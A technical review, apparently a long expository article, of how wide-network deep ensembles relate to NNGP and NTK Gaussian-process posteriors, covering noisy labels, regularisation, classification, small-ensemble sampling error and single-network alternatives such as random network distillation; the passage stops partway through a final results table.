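The usual argument for a posterior is that it gives the best possible predictions if the prior is right. Outside toy problems the prior is never quite right, and He and colleagues say one can't generally tell when the wider error bars will help. One referee couldn't see where the benefit of a posterior interpretation would come from.

We can make the question precise by asking how large the errors would be if we knew where the true function came from. Suppose the truth is a random function g, and the ensemble is so large that its average equals the theoretical mean Q(x) g(X). The error at x is then g(x) − Q(x) g(X). If g follows GP(0, K), the expected squared error is V(K, Q), which is the variance of a standard ensemble. If g follows GP(0, Θ), it is V(Θ, Q), the variance of a modified ensemble. For the test input 60° from x₁ in the running example,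 this gives the following:

| Ensemble | Ensemble variance | Expected squared error if the truth follows GP(0, K) | Expected squared error if the truth follows GP(0, Θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.629 | 0.629 | 1.594 |
| Standard | 0.648 | 0.648 | 1.556 |
| Modified | 1.556 | 0.648 | 1.556 |

If the true function resembles an untrained network, a standard ensemble has error bars of the right size, even though it is not a posterior. Its only flaw is a slightly less accurate mean than the last-layer ensemble's, with an expected squared error of 0.648 instead of 0.629. The modified ensemble would be badly underconfident here. If the true function is instead drawn from GP(0, Θ), the modified ensemble is correct and the standard ensemble's variance is too small by a factor of 2.4.

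Being Bayesian therefore doesn't make an ensemble more cautious. The narrowest and widest ensembles in the table are both exact posteriors, and they differ because their priors differ. It matters more in practice whether the prior's variance suits the problem. The experiments suggest that the extra variance of Θ helps when the test data have drifted from the training data and hurts slightly when they haven't.

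### What could justify Θ as a prior?

The best argument for Θ is that it is consistent with the predictions people already use. Only Θ and its multiples have a posterior mean equal to the mean of a trained ensemble for every data set. Anyone who accepts the ensemble's average prediction and wants error bars that follow from it by Bayes' rule can therefore choose only the scale of Θ.

Zanger and colleagues point out that a linear model with the network's gradients as features and independent normal weights has this prior. They call its posterior the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network. However, a Bayesian neural network in the usual sense has a prior over the weights of the network itself. This gives the prior GP(0, K) on functions, and conditioning it on the data gives the NNGP posterior, with a variance of 0.629 instead of 1.556 in the running example. "The posterior of a wide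 network" can therefore mean either the NNGP posterior or the NTK-GP posterior, which is the posterior of the linearised network.

Θ is an odd description of belief, partly because it depends on the training method. Doubling the learning rate of one layer doubles that layer's contribution to the kernel, which changes the prior even though the data and the initial functions stay the same.

The prior also depends heavily on depth. In the running example, a network with ten hidden layers has a prior variance of 11 at an input of length 1, while the outputs of the untrained network have variance 1. Few people who make a network deeper do so because they expect the target values to be larger.

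The scale of the prior is also a free choice. With noiseless data, scaling the prior covariance Θ by any positive c leaves the posterior mean unchanged and multiplies the posterior variance by c. In the running example, c = 0.5 gives a prior variance of 1, the same as for untrained networks. The posterior variance is then 0.778 at 60°, still larger than the standard ensemble's 0.648, but 0.999 at 120°, slightly below the standard ensemble's 1.007. The proof that the modified ensemble is never narrower than the standard one therefore depends on the convention c = 1.

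Replacing K with Θ doesn't remove the earlier faults either. The variance still doesn't depend on the targets, and in the running example it is still 0 along the ray through x₁. He et al. leave open how to choose the architecture and weight variances so that Θ encodes sensible prior beliefs.

If we want the NTK-GP posterior, we could also compute it directly, without training any networks. A referee raised this option for small and medium-sized data sets, where software can calculate Θ and solve the equations exactly. This requires a matrix with one row and one column for each training example, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. For the 700,000 flights in the regression experiment, the matrix would have 490 billion entries. Training a modified ensemble avoids that matrix, but for networks of practical width it yields only approximate samples from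 the posterior.

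## What changes with noisy labels, regularisation and classification?

The theory so far treats every training label as correct. A wide network trained to convergence with squared error fits every label exactly, as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process does when the observation noise is zero. In practice, labels contain measurement errors and mistakes, practitioners penalise large weights, and they usually train classifiers with a loss other than squared error. Each of these changes the distribution of trained networks.

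### What exact fitting does to noisy labels

Suppose each label is the true function's value plus independent Gaussian noise with variance s². The posterior formulas for a kernel k become

mean: k(x,X) [k(X,X) + s²I]⁻¹ Y

variance: k(x,x) − k(x,X) [k(X,X) + s²I]⁻¹ k(X,x)

The noise adds s² to each label's variance but doesn't change the covariance between labels, because their errors are independent. In the running example with s² = 0.25, the NTK-GP posterior at the test input has mean 0.942/2.25 = 0.419 and variance 2 − 0.942²/2.25 = 1.605, compared with 0.471 and 1.556 without noise. At the training input x₁, the mean is 0.889 instead of 1, and the variance is 0.222 instead of 0.

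Noise matters much more when nearby labels conflict. Suppose a second training input lies 10° from x₁, on the side away from the test input, with target 0. The target falls from 1 to 0 over a short distance, which noise with variance 0.25 could easily explain. Networks that fit both labels exactly extend this slope as if it were real, so the mean prediction at the test input is 1.54, higher than either label. With s² = 0.25, the posterior mean there is 0.54.

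### A penalty that plays the part of noise

To allow for noise, we can penalise the distance between the weights θ and their initial values θ₀. Training then minimises

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (β/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

For the linearised network, this comes directly from Bayes' rule. If each weight's change from θ₀ has a normal prior with variance 1, the negative log posterior is the sum of squared errors divided by 2s², plus ½‖θ − θ₀‖² and a constant. Multiplying by s² gives the loss above with β = s². The most probable weights of a Gaussian posterior are also its mean, so the trained network computes a posterior mean:

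f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x,X) [Θ(X,X) + βI]⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, proposed this penalty for data with wrong labels, along with a second method that gives the same weights as the penalty at every training step. The second method gives each training example its own extra trainable number bᵢ, adds √β·bᵢ to the network's output for that example, and discards these numbers after training. The network and the extra numbers together fit the labels exactly, but the extra numbers absorb part of the noise. On images with corrupted labels, both methods did at least as well as early stopping, a strong baseline that can reach 84% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs when 60% of the training labels are corrupted.

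As β approaches 0, the formula approaches the exact fit. As β grows, the network stays closer to its initial function. Training closes a fraction λ/(λ + β) of the gap between the initial outputs and the labels along an eigenvector of Θ(X,X) with eigenvalue λ. For the two inputs 10° apart, the eigenvalue is 3.915 for the average of their outputs and 0.085 for the difference. With β = 0.25, the network closes 94% of the gap in the average but only 25% of the gap in the difference.

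The penalty also removes two difficulties of the noise-free theory. Small eigenvalues no longer make training extremely slow, because the outputs approach their final values at a rate of at least β in every direction. The matrix Θ(X,X) + βI also always has an inverse.

The value of β depends on how the loss is written. Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, average the squared error over the N examples and add β_N‖θ − θ₀‖². They show that the noise variance is then Nβ_N. Anyone who keeps β_N fixed while doubling the data therefore doubles the assumed noise. (The proof in their appendix loses the factor N along the way, but the lemma in the main text is right.)

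### Does the network stay linear?

The formula assumes that a wide network trained with the penalty stays close to its linearised version. Earlier proofs of this relied on the training errors shrinking to zero, which the penalty prevents. Clerico and Guedj (2023), in *A note on regularised NTK dynamics with an application to PAC-Bayesian training*, proved that the network stays close for a general loss, but with the layers widening one after another and over a fixed training time.

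*A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions for squared error. With high probability, the gap between the two networks is at most a constant times (log n)^c/√n throughout training, where c depends only on the architecture. The network's curvature vanishes as it widens, so the penalty dominates the curvature of the loss. The gradient therefore shrinks exponentially, and the weights move only a bounded distance.

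*On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020) shows that ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, makes the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network decay and the network's output go to 0 everywhere, even at the training inputs. The theorem depends on a conjecture about wide networks that has been proved only for polynomial activations.

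This happens, roughly, because the squared length of the initial weight vector grows with the number of weights, while fitting the labels lowers the loss by a fixed amount. In a wide enough network, shrinking the weights therefore lowers the regularised loss more than fitting the data does.

Weight decay still works in practice, partly because training stops long before the collapse. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari find that test accuracy peaks after a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the decay strength. Feature learning can also prevent the collapse, as *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) shows for ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. But in the fixed-kernel limit, only a penalty on distance from the initial weights is equivalent to observation noise.

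### Randomised priors

The penalty gives each member a sensible mean, but it doesn't make the variance across members equal the posterior variance. In the running example with β = 0.25, the variance across members at x₁ is 0.012, while the posterior variance is 0.222. All members are trained on the same noisy label and give it the same weight, so the variance across them doesn't reflect the possibility that the label is wrong.

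Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have a remedy that is exact for linear models. Each member draws its own weights from the prior, and the penalty pulls it towards that draw. It also gets its own copy of the labels with fresh noise ε of variance s² added. For a linear model with kernel k, the trained member is

g(x) = g₀(x) + q (Y + ε − g₀(X)), where q = k(x,X) [k(X,X) + s²I]⁻¹

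The average over ε and the prior draw is the posterior mean, qY. The variance is

k(x,x) + q [k(X,X) + s²I] qᵀ − 2 q k(X,x)

By the definition of q, the middle term equals q k(X,x), which leaves the posterior variance, k(x,x) − q k(X,x). The added label noise contributes s²qqᵀ to this variance, mostly near the data. In the running example, omitting the noise would reduce the variance at x₁ from 0.222 to 0.025 for a linear model with kernel Θ.

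In a wide network, the initial weights can serve as the prior draw, but the argument then fails for the same reason as without noise, because the initial function has covariance K and not Θ. The function δ of He and colleagues again supplies the missing variance. For s² = β = 0.25, the running example gives:

| Ensemble | Mean at x₁ | Variance at x₁ | Mean at test input | Variance at test input |
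|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 0.889 | 0.012 | 0.419 | 0.665 |
| Randomised priors | 0.889 | 0.210 | 0.419 | 0.709 |
| Randomised priors plus δ (NTK-GP posterior) | 0.889 | 0.222 | 0.419 | 1.605 |
| Last layer only, noisy labels and penalty (NNGP posterior) | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.487 | 0.703 |

At the training input, randomised priors give nearly the same variance as the NTK-GP posterior, because label noise accounts for most of it. At 60° they give less than half the NTK-GP variance. Their variance is then very close to that of the NNGP posterior, as it was for standard ensembles without noise.

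Osband and colleagues prefer a second version, in which each member is the sum of a fixed random function and a trainable network, and the penalty pulls the trainable weights towards zero. For linear models this also gives exact posterior samples. They developed it for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. If an agent has never received a reward, all members of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict 0 everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to explore. The fixed random functions keep the members' predictions different in situations the agent hasn't tried.

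In their reinforcement learning experiments, this version did much better than the first, which suggests that it helps to separate the initial weights' roles as a prior and as a starting point for training. However, the exact result does not carry over to wide ReLU networks. By Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari's theorem, a penalty towards zero would eventually remove the trainable part and leave only the random function, which ignores the data.

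All of this assumes that every label has the same noise variance. If the variances differ but are known, dividing each label and the network's output for it by that label's noise standard deviation restores the equal-noise case. In the original deep-ensemble recipe, each network learns the noise variance together with the mean, so this argument holds only approximately.

### Choosing the prior mean

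As without noise, a member's initial function f₀ acts as its prior mean, and few people would choose a random function for that purpose. In their 2026 paper, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues replace it by training the shifted network

f(x,θ) − f(x,θ₀) + m(x)

where m is any function the user chooses. The shift doesn't affect the gradients with respect to θ, so Θ still governs training, and the wide network ends at the posterior mean for a prior with mean m. The result no longer depends on the initial weights, so a single network can replace the average of a large ensemble, but an ensemble of shifted networks has no spread.

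The method requires storing θ₀ and evaluating the initial network for each prediction. Setting the last layer's weights to zero also gives m = 0 without this storage and computation, but it makes the gradients of all earlier layers zero. The network then converges to the NNGP posterior mean, which is 0.487 in the running example instead of 0.419.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues compared trained networks with the formula on synthetic data and three standard regression data sets. The gap shrank with width on all of them. They also compared prediction errors on Kin8nm, a data set about a simulated robot arm:

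| Method | Root-mean-square test error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, approximated with 200 points | 0.075 |
| One wide network, with penalty and shift to m = 0 | 0.099 |
| Ensemble of five wide networks | 0.104 |
| Small single network | 0.201 |
| One wide network without the penalty | 0.788 |

The single shifted network does about as well as five networks, as the theory leads us to expect. The comparison with the last row is less informative, because the shift removes the random initial function as well as adding a prior mean, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. The table also has no error bars and doesn't test uncertainty.

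In another experiment, they trained a network on one sum of sine waves, then used it as m for a second target with the same slow wave but different fast ones. This gave a lower test error than training from scratch, especially with 20 or fewer examples.

### Computing the posterior variance by training

Shifted networks can also estimate the posterior variance, if we train them on artificial labels. In 2024, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues derived a method from the eigenvectors of Θ(X,X). Each eigenvector has one entry per training input, so it can serve as a set of labels. Let pᵢ(x) be the prediction of a shifted, regularised network trained on the i-th eigenvector, and λᵢ the matching eigenvalue. The posterior variance is

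Θ(x,x) − Σᵢ λᵢ pᵢ(x)² − s² q qᵀ

where q is now Θ(x,X) [Θ(X,X) + s²I]⁻¹. The last term is the average squared prediction of shifted networks trained on pure noise of variance s².

The running example has one training input, so the only eigenvector is the number 1 and its eigenvalue is 2. A network trained on the label 1 predicts 0.419 at the test input. The first two terms give 2 − 2 × 0.419² = 1.649, and subtracting 0.25 × 0.419² = 0.044 gives 1.605, as before.

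Leaving out the noise term avoids training extra networks and can only overestimate the variance. The overestimate is at most s² at the training inputs and at most a quarter of the prior variance anywhere. Leaving out eigenvectors with small eigenvalues also gives an upper bound on the variance.

Their test was a one-dimensional regression problem with one network for the mean and five for the variance. The result looked like the exact posterior, but they compared the two only by eye. They found the eigenvectors by decomposing the full matrix of gradients, which they say is infeasible for larger problems. They propose less demanding decompositions but did not try them.

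### Why cross-entropy breaks the formula

Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability they give to the correct class. With two classes labelled 0 and 1, the network's output f becomes a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the wide network follows

df(x)/dt = −Θ(x,X) (p(X) − Y)

The kernel is the same as before, but p is a nonlinear function of f, so the equation is no longer linear and the matrix exponential doesn't solve it. The trained outputs also depend nonlinearly on the initial outputs, so they are not Gaussian. The Bayesian posterior for class labels isn't Gaussian either, even when the prior is a Gaussian process.

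Training also never converges, because no finite output gives a probability of exactly 1. Suppose x₁ in the running example has class label 1 and a member starts with output 0 at both inputs. At the test input, 60° from x₁, the member gives class 1 a probability of 0.80 at time 10, 0.97 at time 1,000 and 0.999 at time 1,000,000. The variance of f across members settles at 0.648, the same as with squared error, while the mean keeps growing. Given enough time, nearly all members will give class 1 a probability close to 1 at an input far from the only training example.

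The penalty on distance from the initial weights prevents this. With β = 0.25, the same member settles at a probability of 0.67. Clerico and Guedj's theorem covers this case, but we have to solve for the final outputs numerically.

### Regression on class labels

The usual workaround, which He and colleagues used, is to train with squared error on one-hot labels, which are vectors with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Each class then has its own output, and the Gaussian formulas apply to each output.

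The outputs are not probabilities, and applying the softmax function directly, which exponentiates the outputs and divides by their sum, works poorly. With ten classes, a perfect output of one 1 and nine 0s would give the correct class a probability of only 0.23. He and colleagues therefore first divide the outputs by a temperature T. With T = 0.1, the same output gives a probability above 0.999. They choose T by minimising cross-entropy on a held-out tenth of the training images.

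The temperature is a single number fitted to familiar images, so it may not suit unfamiliar ones. It also can't correct for the size of the targets. Multiplying the one-hot targets by κ multiplies the mean output by κ but leaves the spread across members unchanged. In the running example without noise, the mean at the test input is 0.59 standard deviations from 0 when κ = 1 and 2.3 when κ = 4. The temperature divides the mean and the spread by the same number, which leaves this ratio unchanged. He and colleagues first match κ to the typical size of the untrained outputs and then tune κ on validation accuracy, which also depends only on familiar images.

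Gaussian noise also describes class labels poorly. Their image experiments use a noise standard deviation of 0.1 for every image, although real labels are least certain where classes overlap. Squared error penalises an output of 1.5 for the correct class as much as an output of 0.5, even though the first is a more confident correct answer. The experiments on one-hot ensembles are therefore only indirect evidence about the cross-entropy ensembles that most people train.

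## How well do five or ten networks estimate the Gaussian process, and can one network do the job?

In the infinite-width limit, the members of a deep ensemble are independent draws from one Gaussian process, so the spread of five trained networks estimates that process's variance from five samples. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, and training more networks takes proportionally more compute. Several researchers have therefore tried to get the variance from a single network.

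### The error from having few members

Let σ² be the variance of the Gaussian process at some input, and let s² be the sample variance of the M members' outputs there, computed with divisor M − 1. For independent Gaussian draws, (M − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is M − 1 and variance is 2(M − 1). So s² has mean σ² and standard error σ²√(2/(M − 1)).

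In the running example, the variance at the test input 60° from x₁ is 0.648. Ensembles of different sizes would estimate it as follows:

| Networks M | Standard error, relative to σ² | Range of 95% of estimates, as a multiple of σ² | The same range when σ² = 0.648 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.03 to 3.69 | 0.02 to 2.39 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.79 | 0.08 to 1.81 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.11 | 0.19 to 1.37 |
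| 20 | 32% | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.30 to 1.12 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.74 to 1.30 | 0.48 to 0.84 |

Estimating the variance with a standard error of 10% would take 201 networks. The distribution of estimates is also skewed, so about 59% of five-member ensembles underestimate the variance, and a few overestimate it badly. The modification that turns ensemble members into samples from the NTK-GP posterior multiplies the variance at this input by 2.4. About one in twenty standard ensembles of five overestimates the variance by at least that factor by chance.

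The original deep-ensemble recipe divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of networks, M, instead of M − 1. This makes the ensemble variance too small on average, by 20% for five networks and 10% for ten.

The ensemble's average prediction is noisy too, with variance σ²/M around the Gaussian process mean. If the true function is a draw from GP(0, K), this noise raises the expected squared error from σ² to (1 + 1/M)σ². With five members, the expected squared error at the test input is 0.778 instead of 0.648.

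Both effects make error bars too narrow. The usual interval, 1.96 sample standard deviations on either side of the average, contains the true value only 85% of the time with five members and 91% with ten. To reach 95%, the interval must extend 3.04 sample standard deviations with five members and 2.37 with ten. These figures assume that the members are exact draws from the right process, so the usual error bars would be too narrow even if the theory had no flaws.

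### When the noise matters less

Many users need only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty, and for this a small ensemble can be good enough. In the running example, the variance is 0.230 at 30° from x₁ and 0.648 at 60°. When both inputs lie on the same side of x₁, fewer than 3% of five-member ensembles rank them in the wrong order, because the members' deviations at the two inputs are strongly correlated. An ensemble with a small spread at one input therefore usually has a small spread at the other. When the inputs lie on opposite sides, 13% of ensembles get the order wrong.

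Networks with several outputs also provide more information per member. Zanger and colleagues prove that in the infinite-width limit the outputs of one network are independent, even though they share every hidden layer. Under squared error each output also has the same variance, since the labels don't affect it. Five networks with ten class outputs therefore give 10 × 4 = 40 degrees of freedom for the variance averaged over classes, and its standard error falls from 71% to 22%. This may partly explain why, in the tests on small greyscale images, going from 3 networks to 15 raised the AUROC only from 0.923 to 0.940.

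### Covariances and rank

A small ensemble estimates covariances even less reliably than variances. Two test inputs at 60° on opposite sides of x₁ have a true covariance of −0.243 (a correlation of −0.375), but the sample covariance is positive in 23% of five-member ensembles. With two networks, the sample correlation is always 1 or −1, whatever the true value.

The sample covariance matrix also has rank at most M − 1 for any number of inputs, because the M deviations from the average add up to zero and so at most M − 1 of them are linearly independent. With five networks and 1,000 test inputs, for example, the matrix has 1,000 eigenvectors, but the networks' predictions vary along at most four of them. For every other eigenvector, the five networks agree exactly on the corresponding weighted sum of predictions, although the Gaussian process is uncertain about it.

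This matters when we need a joint distribution from the ensemble, for example to condition on a new measurement or choose a batch of experiments. The sample covariance matrix then has no inverse, and the ensemble assigns zero variance to quantities that the training data do not determine.

### Turning an ensemble into a full Gaussian process

Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Deep Ensemble through Functional Variational Inference*, define a Gaussian process, DE-GP, directly from the ensemble members. Its mean is their average m(x), and its kernel is their sample covariance plus a small constant λ on the diagonal. The constant makes the covariance matrix invertible by adding independent noise at each input. This noise adds variance in directions where the sample covariance has none, but it doesn't vary smoothly across inputs as the networks' functions do.

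Leaving λ aside, a draw from this process is

m(x) + (1/√M) Σᵢ zᵢ (gᵢ(x) − m(x))

where gᵢ is the i-th member and the zᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. We can draw as many functions as we like, but each is a mixture of the same M networks. The construction alone doesn't reduce the sampling error. The improvement has to come from how Deng and colleagues train the networks.

They changed the training because of an experiment in an earlier version of the paper, *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). The experiment fitted ensembles of 50 networks to noisy points on a sine curve and compared them with the NNGP posterior. Without hidden layers, all 50 networks learned the same function. With hidden layers, the networks disagreed very little near the data, even around a point that had been deliberately moved, and larger networks gave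 less reliable uncertainty estimates.

Noisy labels explain the collapse, at least for networks without hidden layers. A straight line has two weights, so with more than two data points there is one best fit, and every member reaches it. A Bayesian posterior still has some spread because it allows for the noise in each label, which an ordinary ensemble does not.

Deng and colleagues use functional variational inference to restore this spread. Variational inference approximates an intractable posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution until it is as close as possible. The functional version compares distributions over functions instead of over weights. Each training step works as follows:

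1. Pass a batch of training inputs, together with some random extra inputs, through all M networks.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of DE-GP at these inputs.
3. Draw 256 samples from this Gaussian and average the log-likelihood that they give the labels.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this Gaussian and the prior at the same inputs, multiply it by a coefficient α, and subtract it from the log-likelihood.
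5. Adjust the weights of all the networks to increase the result.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. At a single input where the members have mean m and variance s² and the prior has mean 0 and variance k, it is

½ [s²/k + m²/k − 1 + log(k/s²)]

For k = 1 and m = 0.471, this is 0.15 when s² = 0.648 and 1.92 when s² = 0.01. It goes to infinity as s² goes to 0, so the networks can't all converge to the same function. The prior is an NNGP kernel, which Deng and colleagues estimate from ten small random networks because the exact kernel takes a lot of computation for deep architectures.

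Since every member's update depends on all the others, the members are no longer independent draws, and the chi-squared calculation doesn't apply. The members also can't be trained on separate machines that don't communicate. Deng and colleagues report that training takes only slightly longer than for an ordinary ensemble.

On the sine-curve problem, DE-GP looked much like the NNGP posterior. On five regression data sets, with ten networks per ensemble, it matched or beat ordinary ensembles and sometimes beat the NNGP posterior. The results on CIFAR-10 photographs need more careful interpretation. Deng and colleagues used ensembles of ten convolutional networks with skip connections, at depths of 20 and 56 layers. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the test labels, so lower is better.

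| Ensemble | Accuracy, 20 layers | Loss, 20 layers | Accuracy, 56 layers | Loss, 56 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.43% | 0.214 | 94.04% | 0.197 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty on large weights | 94.58% | 0.166 | 95.56% | 0.146 |
| DE-GP | 93.71% | 0.196 | 94.24% | 0.195 |
| DE-GP, with a penalty on large weights | 94.67% | 0.164 | 95.55% | 0.148 |

The penalty on large weights accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and it has the same effect on an ordinary ensemble. The divergence from the prior was supposed to prevent overfitting by itself, but with these networks it did not keep the weights small. DE-GP still did better in the tests of uncertainty, with fewer errors at a given confidence level when the test set included house-number photographs and lower calibration error on corrupted images.

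The result is a posterior only in a loose sense. Deng and colleagues set α to 0.1 on images, which gives the prior a tenth of its normal weight, and the penalty on weights adds a second prior that isn't part of the theory. They also acknowledge that the divergence between distributions over whole functions is infinite, which can leave the training objective ill-defined, and they justify using it by its good results on the sine-curve problem. DE-GP is best judged as a training method that keeps ensemble members apart, and it works for that purpose.

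### One trained network and one random one

Random network distillation takes much less computation. It comes from reinforcement learning, where agents use it to find situations they have not met before. The method trains a network u, the predictor, to reproduce the outputs of a fixed network g with random weights on the training inputs X. At a new input x, the squared error (u(x) − g(x))² measures the uncertainty. The method doesn't use the labels Y, which is reasonable in the infinite-width limit because the ensemble variance doesn't depend on them either.

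Zanger and colleagues proved in 2026 that in this limit the method measures the variance of a standard ensemble. The trained predictor follows the usual formula with g(X) in place of the labels, so its error is

u(x) − g(x) = [u₀(x) − g(x)] − Q(x) [u₀(X) − g(X)]

where u₀ is the predictor before training. Now imagine two members of an ordinary ensemble, one that starts from u₀ and one that starts from g, and train both on the same labels Y. The shared term Q(x)Y cancels when we subtract one from the other, and what remains is exactly the right-hand side above. So the error of random network distillation is the disagreement between two trained ensemble members, and we get it by training only one network.

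The difference between two independent draws with variance σ² has variance 2σ², so the ensemble variance is half the expected squared error. One corollary in the paper omits this factor of one half and gives the two as equal, but the argument that follows it divides by 2, and the later theorem for several outputs includes the factor.

For example, suppose the predictor starts at −0.5 at x₁ and 0.2 at the test input, and the random network's values at those inputs are 0.4 and −0.3. Training raises the predictor by 0.9 at x₁ and by 0.471 × 0.9 = 0.424 at the test input, where it ends at 0.624. The error at the test input is 0.924, and half its square is 0.427. Half the squared error averages 0.648 over many random starts.

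A single squared error is as noisy as the sample variance of two networks, so practitioners give both the predictor and its target K outputs, usually called heads, and average the squared errors. The heads are independent in the limit, so half the mean squared error of K heads has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 networks. The ensemble needs the extra network because its mean has to be estimated, while the distillation error is known to have mean 0. One predictor with four heads estimates the variance as well as five networks do, and one with 512 heads has a standard error of about 6%.

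The equivalence requires both networks to have the same architecture and scale. In general, the error has the variance of an ensemble whose initial kernel is the sum of the two networks' kernels. Doubling the random network's outputs quadruples its kernel and raises half the expected squared error at the test input from 0.648 to 1.62. Tuning the random network's scale changes the size of the uncertainty but not how it ranks the inputs.

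### How far the equivalence holds in practice

To test the result, Zanger and colleagues trained 512 separate networks and one distillation model with 512 heads on ten training points in three dimensions. As the networks got wider, the gap between the two estimates at 5,000 test points shrank clearly, and the estimates became more correlated. Some gap would remain even at infinite width, because two independent estimates, each based on 512 networks or heads, typically differ by about 9%. The paper shows these results only as plots. The test problem is also very small, and Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation gets worse with more data, which suggests that larger problems need wider networks.

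At finite width, adding heads has diminishing returns because all the heads share the same hidden layer. In the running example before training, the random hidden weights determine a kernel K̂, and given those weights the heads are draws from a Gaussian process with that kernel. More heads therefore estimate K̂ more precisely but don't reduce the variation in K̂ itself. Averaged over the predictor and the random network, K̂(x,x) varies by 16% if each network has 100 hidden units and by 5% if each has 1,000.

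Deng and colleagues found some evidence that sharing layers also matters in trained networks. They gave one 20-layer network ten heads and trained the heads as an ensemble. If the heads had been independent, the network would have been nearly as good as ten separate ones. Their training method, which pushes the heads apart, gave better accuracy and better uncertainty estimates than ordinary training.

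Random network distillation still seems to work well. In the greyscale-image tests, it reached an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.940 for an ensemble of 15 networks. The networks in that comparison were far from infinitely wide. An ensemble trained on labels learns features useful for predicting those labels, while a predictor trained on random targets learns different features, so the two methods could have similar AUROCs but disagree about individual images.

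### Posterior samples from the same method

Zanger and colleagues also give a version that samples the NTK-GP posterior. It replaces the random network g with δ, the function that He and colleagues add to each ensemble member. The initial error then has kernel K + Δ = Θ, and the error after training has the NTK-GP posterior variance.

The factor of one half disappears because the two kernels add up to Θ instead of 2K. In the running example, the error at the test input has variance 1.556. Adding the error of one head to an estimate of the posterior mean gives one posterior sample, and K heads give up to K independent samples. The user needs to train two networks, one for the mean and one for the errors, while an ensemble with the same modification would need K networks.

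The mean network should estimate Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ Y without the randomness of its own initial function. A standard network keeps that randomness, so adding its function to the errors would increase the variance at the test input by 0.648. The shifted network of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues avoids this by subtracting its initial function.

### Learning the variance as a regression target

In *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025), Zanger and colleagues had taken a different route to the NTK-GP variance, with no random targets. The variance at x is Θ(x,x) minus the term

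Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ Θ(X,x)

This has the same form as the prediction of a wide network that starts from the zero function and trains on the labels Θ(X,x), where each training point's label is its kernel value with the test input. In the running example, the single label is 0.942, so the network predicts 0.471 × 0.942 = 0.444 at the test input, and the posterior variance is 2 − 0.444 = 1.556. The calculation has no sampling error because nothing in it is random.

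In this form, the method needs a new network for every test input. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues avoid this by training one network for each of the largest eigenvectors of Θ(X,X). Contextual similarity distillation instead gives one network a second input c, the context, and trains it on pairs of a training point xᵢ and a context cⱼ, with the kernel value between them as the label. The network's output is the dot product of a feature vector for x and another for c. Setting both x and c to a new input gives the uncertainty there in a single forward pass.

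This introduces two approximations. The network has to generalise to contexts it never trained on, and training on one context changes its outputs for others. The practical version also computes the labels from the gradients of the last layer only, to save time. For a wide network those gradients give K instead of Θ. If we follow the formula with these labels, and assume that training on one context doesn't affect the others, the variance at the test input is

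K(x,x) − Q(x) K(X,x) = 1 − 0.471 × 0.609 = 0.713

This is much closer to the standard ensemble's 0.648 than to the posterior's 1.556. The method is derived for the NTK-GP posterior, but the version people would run may estimate something closer to a standard ensemble's variance.

In the greyscale-image tests, the single network had an AUROC of 0.966 when the contexts came from the training images. Using distorted copies of those images as contexts raised this to 0.982, and using unlabelled images from the unfamiliar sets raised it to 0.986. The last figure is an upper bound on what to expect, because users rarely have examples of the inputs they want to detect. The single network's accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 97.2% for 15 networks, so even with a good uncertainty estimate, one network lacks the accuracy gain of an ensemble.

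Zanger and colleagues also used the estimate to give an agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. The agent had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze and received no other reward until it got there. They ran three versions of the task with ten random seeds each. Contextual similarity distillation was the only method that found the goal in every run, and random network distillation was the next best.

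### Sampling around a network that is already trained

All the methods so far either use the kernel at infinite width or approximate it with untrained networks. The approach of Wilson and colleagues uses the tangent kernel of one network after training, Θ̂, which depends on the features the network has learned. They perturb the weights in copies of the network's linear approximation and refit each copy to the data. If the perturbations have standard deviation γ and the loss is squared error, the refitted copies are exact samples from a Gaussian process with variance

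γ² [Θ̂(x,x) − Θ̂(x,X) Θ̂(X,X)⁻¹ Θ̂(X,x)]

provided that the gradients at the training inputs are linearly independent. The user still estimates this variance from a finite number S of copies, with the same relative standard error, √(2/(S − 1)). But each copy starts close to a solution and needs only a short training run, so a larger sample is affordable.

Because γ only scales the variance, after training the user can pick the value that gives the best calibration on held-out data. This lets the labels influence the size of the error bars, which they can't do in a standard wide ensemble.

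The savings are large. On the biggest regression data set in their main comparison, which concerns protein structure, refitting took 1.4 seconds, while training a deep ensemble took 1,015 seconds. The error was also lower, at 0.623 compared with 0.741. On a simulated robot arm the two had the same error, but the ensemble had the better likelihood. For small images the comparison was as follows:

| Training images | Method | Time in seconds | Calibration error | AUROC |
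|---|---|---|---|---|
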